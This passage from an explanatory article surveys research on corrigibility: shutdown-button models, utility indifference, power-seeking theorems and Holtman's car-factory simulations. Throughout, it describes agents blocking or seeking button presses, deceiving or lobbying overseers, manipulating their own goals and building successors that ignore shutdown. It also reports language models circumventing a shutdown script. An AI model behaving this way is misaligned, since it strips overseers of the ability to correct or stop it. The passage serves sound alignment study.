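| 1% | 100 days | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 5.6 | 6.0 |

To stay flexible, a patient agent with a 1 percent chance of getting an answer each night will therefore cut its output by two thirds for an average of 100 days. People who judged it by that period would think it was failing at both goals.

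### Gathering resources without a present goal

The agent whose goal depends on a button press also expects to learn whether the button was pressed, so maximizing the average of its two goals leads it to acquire resources early and delay important decisions until it knows.

A thought experiment isolates this behavior. Suppose a signal from a distant galaxy will tell the agent at noon whether to make as many paperclips as possible or to destroy as many as possible. Each answer has a probability of one half, and the agent can't affect the signal. If u is the number of paperclips, the blend is

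0.5·u + 0.5·(−u) = 0.

If the switch were sealed, this agent would have no preferences about anything. When the switch isn't sealed, a machine that can either make or destroy ten paperclips is worth 10 to the agent, because after noon it will use the machine in whichever way is right. Researchers call this a resource-gathering agent because it wants the means to act but has no current use for them.

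Its appetite still depends on u. It would go to great lengths to win an office that controlled the world's paperclip supply, and would care much less about the equivalent office for staples. A purer resource gatherer has a blend of many goals, in which each goal and its exact opposite have the same weight. (This requires a common scale for the goals, like any other blend.)

The same trick can prepare an agent for a change of goal. Suppose everyone knows that an agent serving u today will serve a different goal tomorrow. If it behaves exactly like a permanent u-maximizer until the change, people can exploit it. It will pay a million pounds today for a promise of three million tomorrow that is only honoured if its goal is still u, because a permanent u-maximizer would take that deal. It will also sell things that only tomorrow's goal needs cheaply today, then buy them back at a higher price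 after the change.

One proposed repair gives the agent the goal

u + C·Σ Q(v)·v, where Q(v) = (P(v) + P(−v))/2.

Here P(v) is the probability that v will be the next goal, and C sets how much the agent cares about being ready. Every v in the sum has the same weight as its opposite, so the sum is zero for now and the agent pursues only u. The sum matters only because the agent expects to learn more about which v it will serve, which gives it a reason to keep resources that v or −v would need. An agent maximizing an ordinary blend of u and the likely future goals would instead start making staples today if staples were a likely goal for tomorrow.

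Because of this symmetry, the agent also prepares for goals it will never have. Even if the next goal is certain to be destroying staples, Q still gives a weight of one half to making them. Using P directly would fix that, but the sum would no longer cancel and the agent would stop being a pure u-maximizer today. The agent still accepts some bad trades, though fewer than before.

### Keeping options open without stopping work

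An answer may also arrive gradually. Skalse and Shovelain propose an agent whose goal is the limit of an endless sequence of utility functions, each an improvement on the last. In their example, simulated human minds spend years working out what people value, write down their best guess, and pass their notes to successors who do the same. The agent has to maximize whatever this process would converge to, but it can investigate that in any way it likes and never has to run the process.

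Skalse and Shovelain expect such an agent to do things that are good on most plausible versions of the limit, and to preserve option value until it is very confident. They also expect it not to harm people to learn faster, because the harm would count against the goal it is trying to learn about. The stockpile argument supports the prediction about option value, provided the agent expects to learn enough before it has to make important choices. The prediction that it will do good on most plausible versions is weaker, because a blend maximizer will neglect many plausible goals if a few others have more at stake. A commenter on their proposal worries about the opposite failure, in which the limit could be almost anything and the agent's uncertainty cripples it.

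*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method meant to produce similar caution without listing the possible goals. In one example, a factory robot with a badly written reward breaks expensive equipment. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. The method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty from the robot's task reward. The penalty measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. These other goals can be random.

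Turner and colleagues tested this method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a target without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. In the other, it had to avoid bumping into a pacing person. They scored the agent as if a new goal took over after ten steps, and compared it with an agent that only maximized the task reward. Across 1,000 random new goals, the cautious agent scored higher on 78 percent in the crate world but only 49 percent in the world with the person, and they are unsure why the results differed.

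In a second, more telling test, the cautious agent won by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the new goal rewarded reaching the target and punished the side effect. It lost by only 2 and 20 points when the new goal was the exact opposite, so it had stayed able to pursue either goal.

According to *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), methods that penalize impact discourage whole plans, when it would be better for the agent to start a plan and pause just before the step that destroys option value. For instance, the agent could cut wire to length, which is useful for both paperclips and staples, and stop before bending it, which would commit the agent to one of them. The paper also notes that existing algorithms for maximizing reward under reward uncertainty required a lot of computation and worked only where preserving options wasn't a concern.

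### From flexibility to power

Wire, money and machines raise both the best score the agent could reach for paperclips and the best it could reach for staples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this connection between resources and goals. It defines an agent's power in a situation as the best value the agent could achieve from there, averaged over a range of goals. The definition leaves out the reward for the current moment, which the agent can't affect, and rescales the result. Otherwise, power is the same as V, the quantity a blend maximizer computes when it is about to learn its goal.

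To see why options add power, suppose each place where an agent could settle has a random value between 0 and 1. With one place available, the expected value is 1/2. With two, the agent can pick the better one, and the expected value rises to 2/3. An agent that has been shut down has only one place to settle. Turner and colleagues prove that a situation offering a copy of all of another's options, plus some extra ones, gives at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards. For most goals, agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

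They go further and conjecture that the best policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They haven't proved this, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Many people value money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

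Thorstad also objects by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. But if it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that those states are much alike, then counting options doesn't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

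Thorstad's third objection is that the theorem describes what an agent would do if its rewards were shuffled among the states. But an agent maximizes only the rewards it has.

This last objection works against predictions about an unknown agent with one settled goal. It is much weaker against a blend maximizer that expects an answer, because that agent does average over several goals when it decides what to do. Dreamland, however, shows which options matter to this agent. Counting sheep produces no paperclips or staples, so the factory's agent would stay out of Dreamland however large it was. The agent wants only options that help with at least one of its goals, and someone who knows the goals and weights can work out which options those are.

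In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power useful in this way can rank all of an agent's options. Without some information about the goals, we often can't say which of two options gives more power, for example a warehouse full of paperclip machines or one full of staple machines. Tarsney expects the claim to predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which it could use to serve any goal on its list.

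Thorstad's point about degree still applies to a blend. How many resources the agent gathers depends on how much they would advance each component goal, and on whether gathering them would set back any of those goals.

### When flexibility is safe for bystanders

The agent can keep its options open by leaving a crate where it stands, which harms nobody. Buying all the wire in town also keeps its options open, but leaves none for other people who need it.

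In the factory, the scores stop at 10, so once the agent has enough wire for a full day of either product, it gains nothing by taking another spool. If the scores had no upper limit and each spool added half a point to whichever goal won, the agent would have reason to take every spool in town. Diminishing returns in the component goals therefore limit hoarding, just as they limited specialization when the switch was sealed.

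Suppose the scores have no limit, and add a third component goal, with weight w, that counts the neighbors' production. This goal gives the neighbors only limited protection. If the agent can take a spool in the morning and return it at noon with no harm done, it will do so however large w is, because this serves every goal at least as well as leaving the spool alone. If the neighbors lose a morning's work worth 1 point, returning the spool doesn't undo the loss. Taking it then gains half a point with probability 1 − w and loses 1 point with probability w, so the agent takes it whenever w is below one third.

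Unlike a blend, Turner's penalty counts any change in the agent's abilities, including gains, so it would penalize a robot for buying up the wire. But the tests don't show how much protection this adds. In both grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that the agent behaved the same when losses of ability lowered the penalty instead of raising it.

A more direct approach is to preserve people's options rather than the agent's. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes assistants that increase a person's ability to control their environment, so that the assistant doesn't have to infer which of many possible goals the person has. Such an assistant could also stockpile wire, but it would have a reason to put the wire where the owner could use it.

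Control over the channel that carries the answer matters most when the agent and the owner disagree. The mathematical model of waiting assumes that the answer always arrives, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might gain flexibility by going so far away that people can no longer easily reach it to correct it, or by preventing the correction so that it can keep pursuing its current objective.

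## When the agent can influence which goal counts

So far the factory's agent has been unable to affect the switch's final position. Suppose it can now jam the switch, argue with the owner, or keep quiet about a problem that would make the owner change the goal. If the agent expects to score 10 making paperclips and 4 making staples, and p is the probability that the owner switches to staples, its blend is worth 10(1 − p) + 4p. Each reduction of 0.1 in p raises that value by 0.6. The weights now depend partly on the agent's actions, and the blend gives it no reason to avoid influencing them.

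*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot working at a concert. At the door it decides who gets a wristband that allows them to drink, and later it serves at the bar. At the door it loses a point for asking a guest for identification, and a point if one of the rare human checks finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Either reward alone produces sensible behavior, but their sum leads the robot to give everyone a wristband, which earns about 0.99 points per guest, against 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Unlike the signal from a distant galaxy, the wristband is not unriggable, because the robot decides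 who gets one.

An agent can also influence its goal by not asking a question. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it knows that its programmers would answer "cake", it won't ask them which to value, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying undecided lets it cause three deaths at half weight, worth 1.5.

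### The switch problem

Arbital's "switch problem" is to build an agent that changes its goal when someone presses a button, and wants neither to cause nor to prevent the press. The agent must also want to keep this ability, even if it can rewrite its own code.

Arbital explains why programmers couldn't rely on an added function that halts a capable agent after a button press. If the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and the agent can predict that the halt function will mean fewer of them, it will find that deleting the function is one way to make more. The change of goal therefore has to be part of the agent's preferences.

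An agent can have a combined goal that counts one goal, U1, if a button is not pressed and another, U2, if it is. This combined goal rewards the agent for serving U2 after a press, so the agent has no reason to delete the code that makes it do so. But the agent usually expects to score higher in one case than in the other, which gives it a reason to take control of the button.

### A model with three steps

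Soares and colleagues study the special case in which the second goal is to shut down. They don't expect anyone to control a real machine with a button like this. They use it because it is a small, exact model of correction in general. The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent sees which.
3. The agent takes a second action.

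The programmers have a normal goal, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal. They want to combine these into one utility function with five properties:

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
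5. Otherwise, it maximizes the normal goal.

The plain blend achieves the first property easily, because the agent shuts down after a press if shutting down is worth more than carrying on. Choosing how much more it should be worth is difficult, because the value of a shutdown also determines what the agent does before anyone presses the button.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the probability that the shutdown button is pressed is 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, or raise it to 0.9. Either action reduces the value of normal operation to 9. If a shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and lowering the probability is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The table shows what happens as the shutdown becomes more valuable.

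| Value of a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Seek a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

At 0 the agent blocks the button, at 20 it tries to get the button pressed, and at 10 it does neither.

Soares and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The agent will prefer any action that makes a press less likely, even if it would otherwise lose some utility by taking it, as long as the value of a shutdown is low enough (Theorem 1). The same holds for actions that make a press more likely when the value of a shutdown is high enough (Theorem 2). Both proofs use the fact that the agent's expected utility is an average of two values, one if the button is pressed and one if it isn't. Shifting probability toward the better outcome raises expected utility by the amount shifted times the gap between the two values.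 The loss from taking the action is fixed, so a wide enough gap always outweighs it.

In the example, the agent blocks the button if a shutdown is worth less than 7.75 and tries to get it pressed if a shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Any value in between is safe, but this range is so wide only because manipulation loses the agent a whole point. If it loses only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.0025. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people that lose it fewer points, so the designer has to set the value more precisely for the agents with which mistakes matter most.

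Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants to be off, as in Theorem 2, could be dangerous even though it sounds easy to control. If it can't reach its own button, it might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of ways to stop AI agents, Vincent Conitzer has nevertheless proposed deliberately building an advanced AI whose primary goal is to be switched off. The danger would then depend on how easily the AI could get itself switched off without hurting anyone.

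### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that faces these incentives over many steps. The agent runs a car factory and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones each step. A petrol car is worth 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1 point. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build one fewer car in a step to lobby them to press it earlier or later.

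The agent switched to electric cars every time the button was pressed, as its designer would want. But it also lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. Weak lobbying delayed the press by only about one step, while strong lobbying prevented it for all 25 steps of the simulation.

Holtman then varied what an electric car was worth after the press. At 1.5 points or less, the agent lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 or more it lobbied to bring it forward. Of the seven values tested, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying, because a step of electric production was then worth exactly as much as a step of petrol production had been. Holtman's agent predicts the future perfectly, so these runs show which actions best serve the goal rather than what a real system could achieve.

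### How far the result reaches

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It concerns an agent that can press the button, prevent it from being pressed or leave it alone. The agent has orderly preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

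Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it shows much about catastrophes. In real life, people would ask the agent to shut down, and their request would be evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request, even if it would have preferred to continue had nobody asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

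This reply works only if the agent's goals include something like respect for requests, which a blend of paperclips and staples does not. The factory's agent would treat the owner's request as evidence that p had gone up, which would give it more reason to act quickly. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that every AI will resist being shut down, but it is a weak defense of the plain blend.

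Evidence from language models is mixed, as Thorstad shows with an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, removed the resistance in the three models they tested. The original prompt gave the models a task to finish and no reason to value stopping, which resembles the top row of the table. But nobody has shown that these models maximize a weighted blend of goals, and no great harm was at stake.

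### Why a fixed balance doesn't last

A shutdown value of 10 may make the agent behave at first but stop working later if the designer leaves it fixed. In their small model, Soares and colleagues suggest setting the value to the most the agent could achieve in normal operation, but this amount changes as the agent works. They give the example of an agent that is indifferent between normal operation and shutdown until it wins the lottery.

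Suppose the factory wins a large order that doubles the value of normal operation to 20, while a shutdown is still worth 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 15 and blocking it is worth 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1, so the agent blocks it. Suppose instead that a machine breaks and normal operation is worth only 4. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 and seeking a press is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. In both cases, a change in the factory's circumstances made the designer's number wrong, though nobody changed the agent's goal.

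People also can't put off choosing the number until they press the button because, as Holtman points out, the agent could then lobby them about the number as well.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Stuart Armstrong's answer, utility indifference, makes the agent's utility function recalculate the balance itself. He developed it in 2010 as an alternative to making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its button. That belief would be hard to define precisely, and a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very capable machine. Utility indifference changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

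In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent's utility is

- U1, if there is no press;
- U2 + f(a), if there is a press.

Here a is the agent's first action, and the correction f(a) is

f(a) = E[U1 | no press; a] − E[U2 | press; a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects after the press. On average, the agent therefore gets exactly E[U1 | no press; a] whether or not the press happens.

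In the earlier case where a shutdown is worth 0, if the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 0 = 10, so a press is worth 10 to it, the same as no press. If it spends a point on blocking the button, f is 9 and both outcomes are worth 9. Both are also worth 9 if it spends a point on seeking a press. Whatever the probability of a press, the agent loses the point, so it won't spend anything to change that probability. When the large order arrives, f rises to 20 and the two outcomes remain equal in value. The agent still shuts down after a press, because by then f is the same for every option.

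Armstrong later extended the method to any change of goal. When an agent with goal u receives a signal to adopt goal v, its new utility is

v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the change fails],

plus constants left over from earlier changes. (The design includes a tiny chance that the signal fails, so that the last term has a meaning.) In the factory, an agent that expected to score 10 on paperclips and now expects 4 on staples would have a utility of its staple score, minus 4, plus 10. It expects 10 before the switch and 10 after it. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for u until the change and purely for v from then on.

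Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this kind of correction to the concert robot, whose goal changes between the door and the bar. The correction cancels everything the robot would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to guests who look old enough. In Holtman's car factory, a similar correction stopped the lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison.

It matters when the compensation is calculated, though. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests a deliberately simple version that calculates it only once the agent has reached a state where people can press the button. Under that version, the agent may still have an incentive to avoid such states or to turn itself into an agent that has no button.

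### Acting as if nobody will press the button

The corrected agent values every action at E[U1 | no press; a], which no longer includes the second goal. Until someone presses the button, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that cares only about the first goal and is certain that nobody will press it. It knows that someone might, but this doesn't change what it does.

An ordinary blend maximizer that expects an answer at noon saves wire for whichever product turns out to count, but an indifferent agent doesn't. At one minute to noon, the indifferent agent would bend the last of the wire into paperclips for a tiny gain in its paperclip score, even if this left no wire to make staples that afternoon. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

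Holtman's simulations show how wasteful this behavior can be. In one, the agent stopped building cars for a step to improve its petrol assembly line, immediately before the button press that ended petrol car production, so it never used the improvement. In another, a process was going to destroy the agent's electric car production at step ten. The agent could have prevented this early on by giving up a single car, but it didn't. After the button press, it made electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run.

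The agent has the same blindness about the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The software can either bring the machines to a safe halt when the button is pressed or ignore the button. Suppose the safe version reduces the value on the normal goal from 10 to 9.9, and leaving the machines running after a press scores −1,000 on the shutdown goal.

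| Software | Normal value | Shutdown value | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because the correction adds back exactly what the agent loses by making a shutdown worse. By Theorem 6, the agent takes whichever action is better on the normal goal, however small the advantage and however much damage the action does on the shutdown goal. The design therefore meets the requirement that the agent shut down after a press, but not the requirement that it build only machines that do the same.

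Arbital concludes that designers should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. The agent has no particular incentive to destroy its button, but Armstrong notes that it may take the button apart if it needs the materials. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent could also delete their correction without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest making the correction more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal.

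Holtman thinks that Soares and colleagues were too pessimistic, partly because their model puts the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it and the agent has no reason to protect it. When Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, the agent usually avoided changes to it that would have altered the agent's later behavior. Holtman also modified the normal goal to include a huge penalty for letting the value achievable after a press fall below a set minimum. With that penalty, the agent gave up the one car and saved its electric production.

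Holtman claims that the resulting design has all five properties, but the proof depends on assumptions about the world. In a test of the version without the penalty, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars to delete its correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, then went back to lobbying. It also pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised that step's output by even 1 percent, so Holtman relies on designers to make tampering take a lot of resources. If the agent builds other agents to do part of its work, such as making only engines, Holtman mostly expects it to have an incentive to keep control of them anyway. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

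### Pressing the button when the news is bad

Under indifference, the agent values an action by what it expects *given that* there is no press. This creates a stranger problem, because the agent can change what the absence of a press implies.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could first build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, no press means heads, so E[U1 | no press] is 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the correction then gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, which is also 10. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 however the coin lands.

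The trick works however unlikely the good result is. An agent could take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every outcome except the best one. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to behaving destructively after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to remove anything that makes a press more likely after good news, possibly including the programmers' tendency to intervene.

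Holtman reproduced the problem in the car factory, where the agent could gamble a step's ten cars on a chance of twenty and build an arm to press the button if it lost. An agent with a correction modeled on the one above gambled at every probability of winning tested, down to 0.3. Holtman's own correction doesn't depend on the situation before the gamble, and an agent with that correction gambled only when its chance of winning was at least even, which is the right way to judge the bet. It still built the arm when it gambled, because it was indifferent to the button press. Holtman's remedy is again to penalize building the arm.

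Soares and colleagues compare this reasoning to "managing the news", a criticism of decision theories that recommend an act because it would be evidence of a good outcome rather than because it would cause one. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent considers what would happen if something set the button's state from outside, might avoid the problem.

### Fixed weights and the asteroid

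Another response to manipulation is to stop the agent's weights from moving. Arbital considers an agent that, before any press, values an action a at

0.75·E[U1 | no press; a] + 0.25·E[U2 | press; a].

The agent behaves as if the probability of a press were 0.25, regardless of the actual probability. In the earlier example, with a shutdown worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, while blocking it and seeking a press are each worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75. Raising the value of a shutdown to 20 adds 5 to every option, so the agent still leaves the button alone. The two goals no longer need to be in balance, so a lottery win does no damage.

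This agent also keeps caring about its second goal. On the building site, software that obeys the button is worth 0.75 × 9.9 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.4, while software that ignores it is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −242.5. It writes the safe software. Utility indifference turns out to be the extreme case of the same formula, with a weight of 1 on the first goal and 0 on the second, which is why the indifferent agent neglects everything that matters only after a press. (With any other weights, the units of the two goals still affect how the agent trades one against the other.)

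An agent with fixed weights still has the other fault. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose U1 is 10 if the Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't, and a shutdown is worth 10 either way. If the button has nothing to do with the asteroid, the agent's expected score is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10, or about 2.6. But the agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The Earth then survives in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the expected score rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 10.

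The asteroid is as likely to hit as before. The agent acts as if it had cut the danger to 25 percent, because it has ensured that someone presses the button in every case where the asteroid hits, and it always gives the cases with a button press a total weight of 0.25. It would have little reason to try to deflect the asteroid. In the same way, it would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and then act as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning.

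A plain blend maximizer might also want its button pressed when an asteroid is coming, but its reason would be to switch to a goal under which the impact matters less. The fixed-weight agent has no such motive, and it can misuse the button even when the impact matters equally under both goals. Suppose an impact reduces the value of either goal from 10 to 0 and has a 10 percent chance of happening. Leaving the button alone is worth 9. The agent could instead arrange for the button to be pressed in every case except a tiny fraction of those in which the asteroid misses. The Earth is then certain to survive if the button isn't pressed, and it still survives almost 90 percent of the time if the button is pressed. This plan is worth nearly 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 = 9.75, so the agent would have the button pressed almost every time, even though it supposedly doesn't care about the button.

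Arbital calls the fixed weight an "ad-hoc hack" that could also disrupt other parts of the agent's reasoning. The flaw in the asteroid case is that the agent can still choose which events come with a press, even though fixing the weights stops it from gaining when a press becomes more or less likely.

### Choosing for present and future selves

People also make choices that change what they value. In the blog post *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Someone's current values might favor staying child-free, while the values they would have as a parent might favor having adopted. Pettigrew proposes that people in this position should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that they decide using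 their current beliefs about the world and a weighted average of the utilities of all these selves.

Pettigrew's rule averages the present and future selves' evaluations of the same outcome, including the part that comes after the change. The blends in the switch problem above instead use U1 to evaluate what happens if there is no press and U2 to evaluate what happens if there is one.

Another philosopher, Simon Goldstein, has proposed building corrigible AI on this rule. In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point to it. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or let people change its goal to staples and make 500 staples, each worth 10 points under the new goal. An ordinary maximizer judges both futures by its present goal, under which keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 500, so it resists. An agent that follows Pettigrew's rule with equal weights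 values the change at 500 by its present goal and 5,000 by its future goal, for an average of 2,750. If it keeps its goal, its present and future goals are the same and the average is only 1,000, so it accepts the change.

The agent accepts the change only because staples are worth so much. At 3 points per staple, the change is worth (500 + 1,500)/2 = 1,000, and the agent is indifferent. It resists the change if staples are worth less than that and wants it if they are worth more. This balance point follows the same pattern as Theorems 1 and 2. Goldstein recognizes that people would have to "sweeten" each new goal by making it easier to satisfy than the old one.

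Sweetening also encourages what Goldstein calls reward hacking, because the agent does best by acquiring a goal that is very easy to satisfy. For example, it could arrange for each paperclip to be worth 10 points to its future self, then make the same 1,000 paperclips as before. Its present self values them at 1,000 and its future self at 10,000, so the average is 5,500. If people can change the agent's goal but the agent can't, it has a reason to manipulate them into changing it.

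Goldstein offers two remedies. The first, which follows a suggestion of Pettigrew's, gives a future goal less weight the more extreme it is. If each staple is worth 10 points, the agent's present goal needs a weight of about 0.89 to make the agent indifferent to the staple goal. If each staple is worth 100 points, the present goal needs a weight of about 0.99.

This remedy has the same weakness as a fixed shutdown value. If the agent finds a way to make 100 more paperclips, keeping its goal is worth 1,100 and the change is still worth 1,000, so it resists unless someone recalculates the weight. No weight will help if the future self would value the staples too little. If it would value them at 800, every weighted average of 500 and 800 is below 1,000, so the agent refuses the change. The agent would also refuse a goal of shutting down unless its designers gave that goal a high enough score.

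The second remedy penalizes effort. The agent counts its possible future goals only when judging actions that take little effort, perhaps measured by the computation they use, and judges all other actions by its present goal alone. People could then make authorized changes to its goal easy to accept and unauthorized ones hard to bring about. The agent would reject an elaborate plan to hijack its own reward because the plan wouldn't produce enough paperclips to be worthwhile under its present goal.

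However, the threshold distinguishes manipulation from cooperation only by effort, and the two can take similar effort. Goldstein worries about constant low-grade manipulation, in which the agent takes easy, innocent-looking steps that each make a more rewarding goal slightly more likely, and suggests using both penalties together so that such steps aren't worth taking. A long plan can also consist of many small actions that each fall below the threshold, so Goldstein considers limiting their combined effort as well. But an agent that understands its owner well might need only one well-timed remark, which could take too little effort to exceed either limit.

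## Fixing the weights so that the agent leaves the switch alone

With fixed weights, an agent gains nothing by making a press of the switch more or less likely. But Arbital's asteroid example shows that it can still gain by choosing which events come with a press. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described a goal that keeps the fixed weights and also removes that opportunity.

### A hidden die

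Taylor's agent has a task goal, Ua, which counts if the button stays up, and a second goal, Ub, which counts if it goes down. The button can go down only at one particular time, which we can take to be noon. A three-sided die that the agent never sees decides how the button behaves:

- With a tiny probability ε, an invisible mechanism jams the button, so it stays up however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same probability ε, an invisible mechanism pulls the button down, whatever anyone does.
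- Otherwise the button works normally.

The agent's utility is q·Ua if the die jams the button, (1 − q)·Ub if the die pulls it down, and zero if the button works normally. The designer picks q, a number between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a policy is then

ε × ( q·E[Ua | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q)·E[Ub | do(pressed)] ).

Here do(pressed) means that an outside intervention presses the button, whatever the agent or the owner did beforehand. The factor ε multiplies everything, so it has no effect on the agent's choices.

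Suppose, as before, that normal operation is worth 10 and that blocking the button would reduce this to 9. If the die jams the button, the button stays up anyway, so blocking it only loses a point. If the die pulls it down, blocking fails. If the button works normally, blocking succeeds, but the agent scores zero whatever happens. Blocking therefore reduces the first term from 10q to 9q and gains nothing. For the same reason, the agent won't give up a point to get the button pressed.

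The agent still changes its goal at noon. If it sees the button go down, the die can't have jammed it, so the agent can still score only if Ub counts. If the button stays up, it can score only if Ua counts. Until noon the agent maximizes the weighted average, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions, like any blend maximizer that expects to learn which goal counts.

In the asteroid example, Arbital's agent planned to press the button if and only if the asteroid hit, which made an unpressed button evidence that the Earth was safe. Under do(not pressed), the button stays unpressed whether or not the asteroid hits, so the agent gains nothing from the plan.

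The die has to stay hidden from the agent, because an agent that found out the button was working normally would score zero in every outcome and have no preferences. A designer could avoid this problem by leaving out the physical die and having the agent calculate the two do(...) outcomes in its model of the world.

### An earlier rule for ignoring one channel

Taylor's design developed from an idea of Chris Olah's, which Taylor helped formalize in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The aim was to build an agent that pursues its goal but ignores any effect its actions have through one chosen channel. For instance, it might seek reward but ignore any reward it could gain by rewriting the program that calculates it.

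If π is the agent's actual policy, the rule gives an alternative policy π′ the value

Σ P(b | π) · E[U | do(b), π′],

where the sum runs over the possible states b of the channel. The channel's probabilities come from what the agent really does, and stay fixed while it considers doing something else. A policy is acceptable only if no alternative has a higher value. In Taylor's later design, this amounts to matching the weights to the real probabilities of a press and no press.

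Olah and Taylor's example is a game with four actions:

| Action | Score if no press | Score if press |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

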